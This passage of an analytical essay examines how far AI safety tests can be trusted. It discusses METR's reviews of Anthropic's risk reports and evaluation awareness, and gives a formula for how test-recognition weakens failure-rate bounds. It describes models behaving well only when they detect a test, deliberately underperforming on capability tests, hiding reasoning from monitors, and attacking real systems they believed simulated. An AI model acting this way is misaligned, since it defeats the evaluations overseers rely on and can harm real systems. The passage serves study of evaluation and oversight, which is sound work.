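Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed before testing. If the tests catch 90 per cent of flawed models, a clean result reduces that probability to 1.1 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to 7.2 per cent. A developer that doesn't know the detection rate therefore cannot tell how much reassurance a clean result provides. One way to estimate the rate is to train flawed models on purpose and see how many the tests catch. Anthropic's report draws on experience of this kind, but deliberate flaws may be easier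 to find than natural ones.

If METR is right about why the risk was low, Anthropic's conclusion depends on an assumption that its engineers are working to make false, because each more capable model weakens it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The record of this assumption should therefore include an instruction to reread it before the company starts using each new model internally, even one it never releases to the public.

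In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It therefore does not claim to have ruled out misalignment. Its remaining disagreement with METR is mostly about how far the alignment tests and safeguards can be relied on. METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

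Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in the Japanese press, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

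Closer access soon led to a disagreement about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on anything it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible for an early warning threshold, but it leaves open METR's question of whether the threshold had been crossed in July.

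### When a model may recognise a test

Nearly every calculation in reliability engineering assumes that measuring a system does not change how it behaves. In the warehouse, counting the people lying on the floor does not change how many there are, and the people-detector works no better on days when an engineer is testing it. A language model may behave differently when tested, because test scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial, such as a company with no history or a temptation that is too convenient. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up such clues evaluation awareness.

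Conventional machines can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed the engine software in some of its diesel cars to reduce pollution only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. A language model could learn a similar deception without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour in scenarios that look like tests.

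OpenAI found that one of its models reasoned more about oversight as training went on, which it calls "metagaming". This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model would need it to evade monitoring. OpenAI warns that metagaming may stop being visible in the model's written reasoning.

The effect on a test result depends on a, the share of tests that the model recognises. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Only the remaining tests provide evidence, so after n tests without misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate in real use of

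3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If a model completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 0.3 per cent if it recognises none of them as tests and 3 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent of them. If it recognises all of them, the results set no limit, however many tests the developer runs.

Measuring a, the share of tests the model recognises, is harder than testing the warehouse's ceiling cameras with a mannequin. The easiest way is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested, but this gives too low a figure if the model has learned not to mention it. Suppose the reasoning mentions a test in 60 per cent of cases, but the model recognises 90 per cent. The developer would calculate a limit of 0.75 per cent when the correct one is 3 per cent. A training accident like Google's could therefore damage both the detector for shortcuts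 and the detector for test awareness.

Even with a correct value of a, the formula may give the wrong result, because it assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise as tests are typical of real use. A scenario in which a model could seize control of a power grid is harder to disguise than a dull office task. The unrecognised tests may therefore mostly involve low stakes, where a misaligned model would have little reason to misbehave.

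Test awareness could also weaken the argument METR found most convincing, that models are safe because their abilities are limited. The evidence for this comes largely from tests of ability, and a model could deliberately underperform on them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon examines this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. There are reasons to think the effect is still small. A model would have to fail consistently across many tests without leaving signs in its reasoning, and customers who use it for demanding work would notice abilities the tests had missed. But customers rarely ask for the abilities that matter most here, such as acting covertly.

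METR had already raised the issue of test awareness in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). The best available remedy is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, the method that exposed Volkswagen. A developer can take a task from its engineers' daily work, let the model continue it in a sealed copy, and look for differences. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, though it covers only situations that have already arisen. Removing live internet access, as Anthropic did in October, makes evaluations safer but may make them easier to recognise, because an imitation of the web is rarely as large or as untidy as the real one.

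A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. The models that reached the open internet had been told they were in a simulation, and some of them attacked real systems. A developer therefore needs to record two separate assumptions, that models rarely recognise tests and that they never treat real targets as simulated. The second is easier to protect because a check on the network connection works whether or not the model treats its targets as real.
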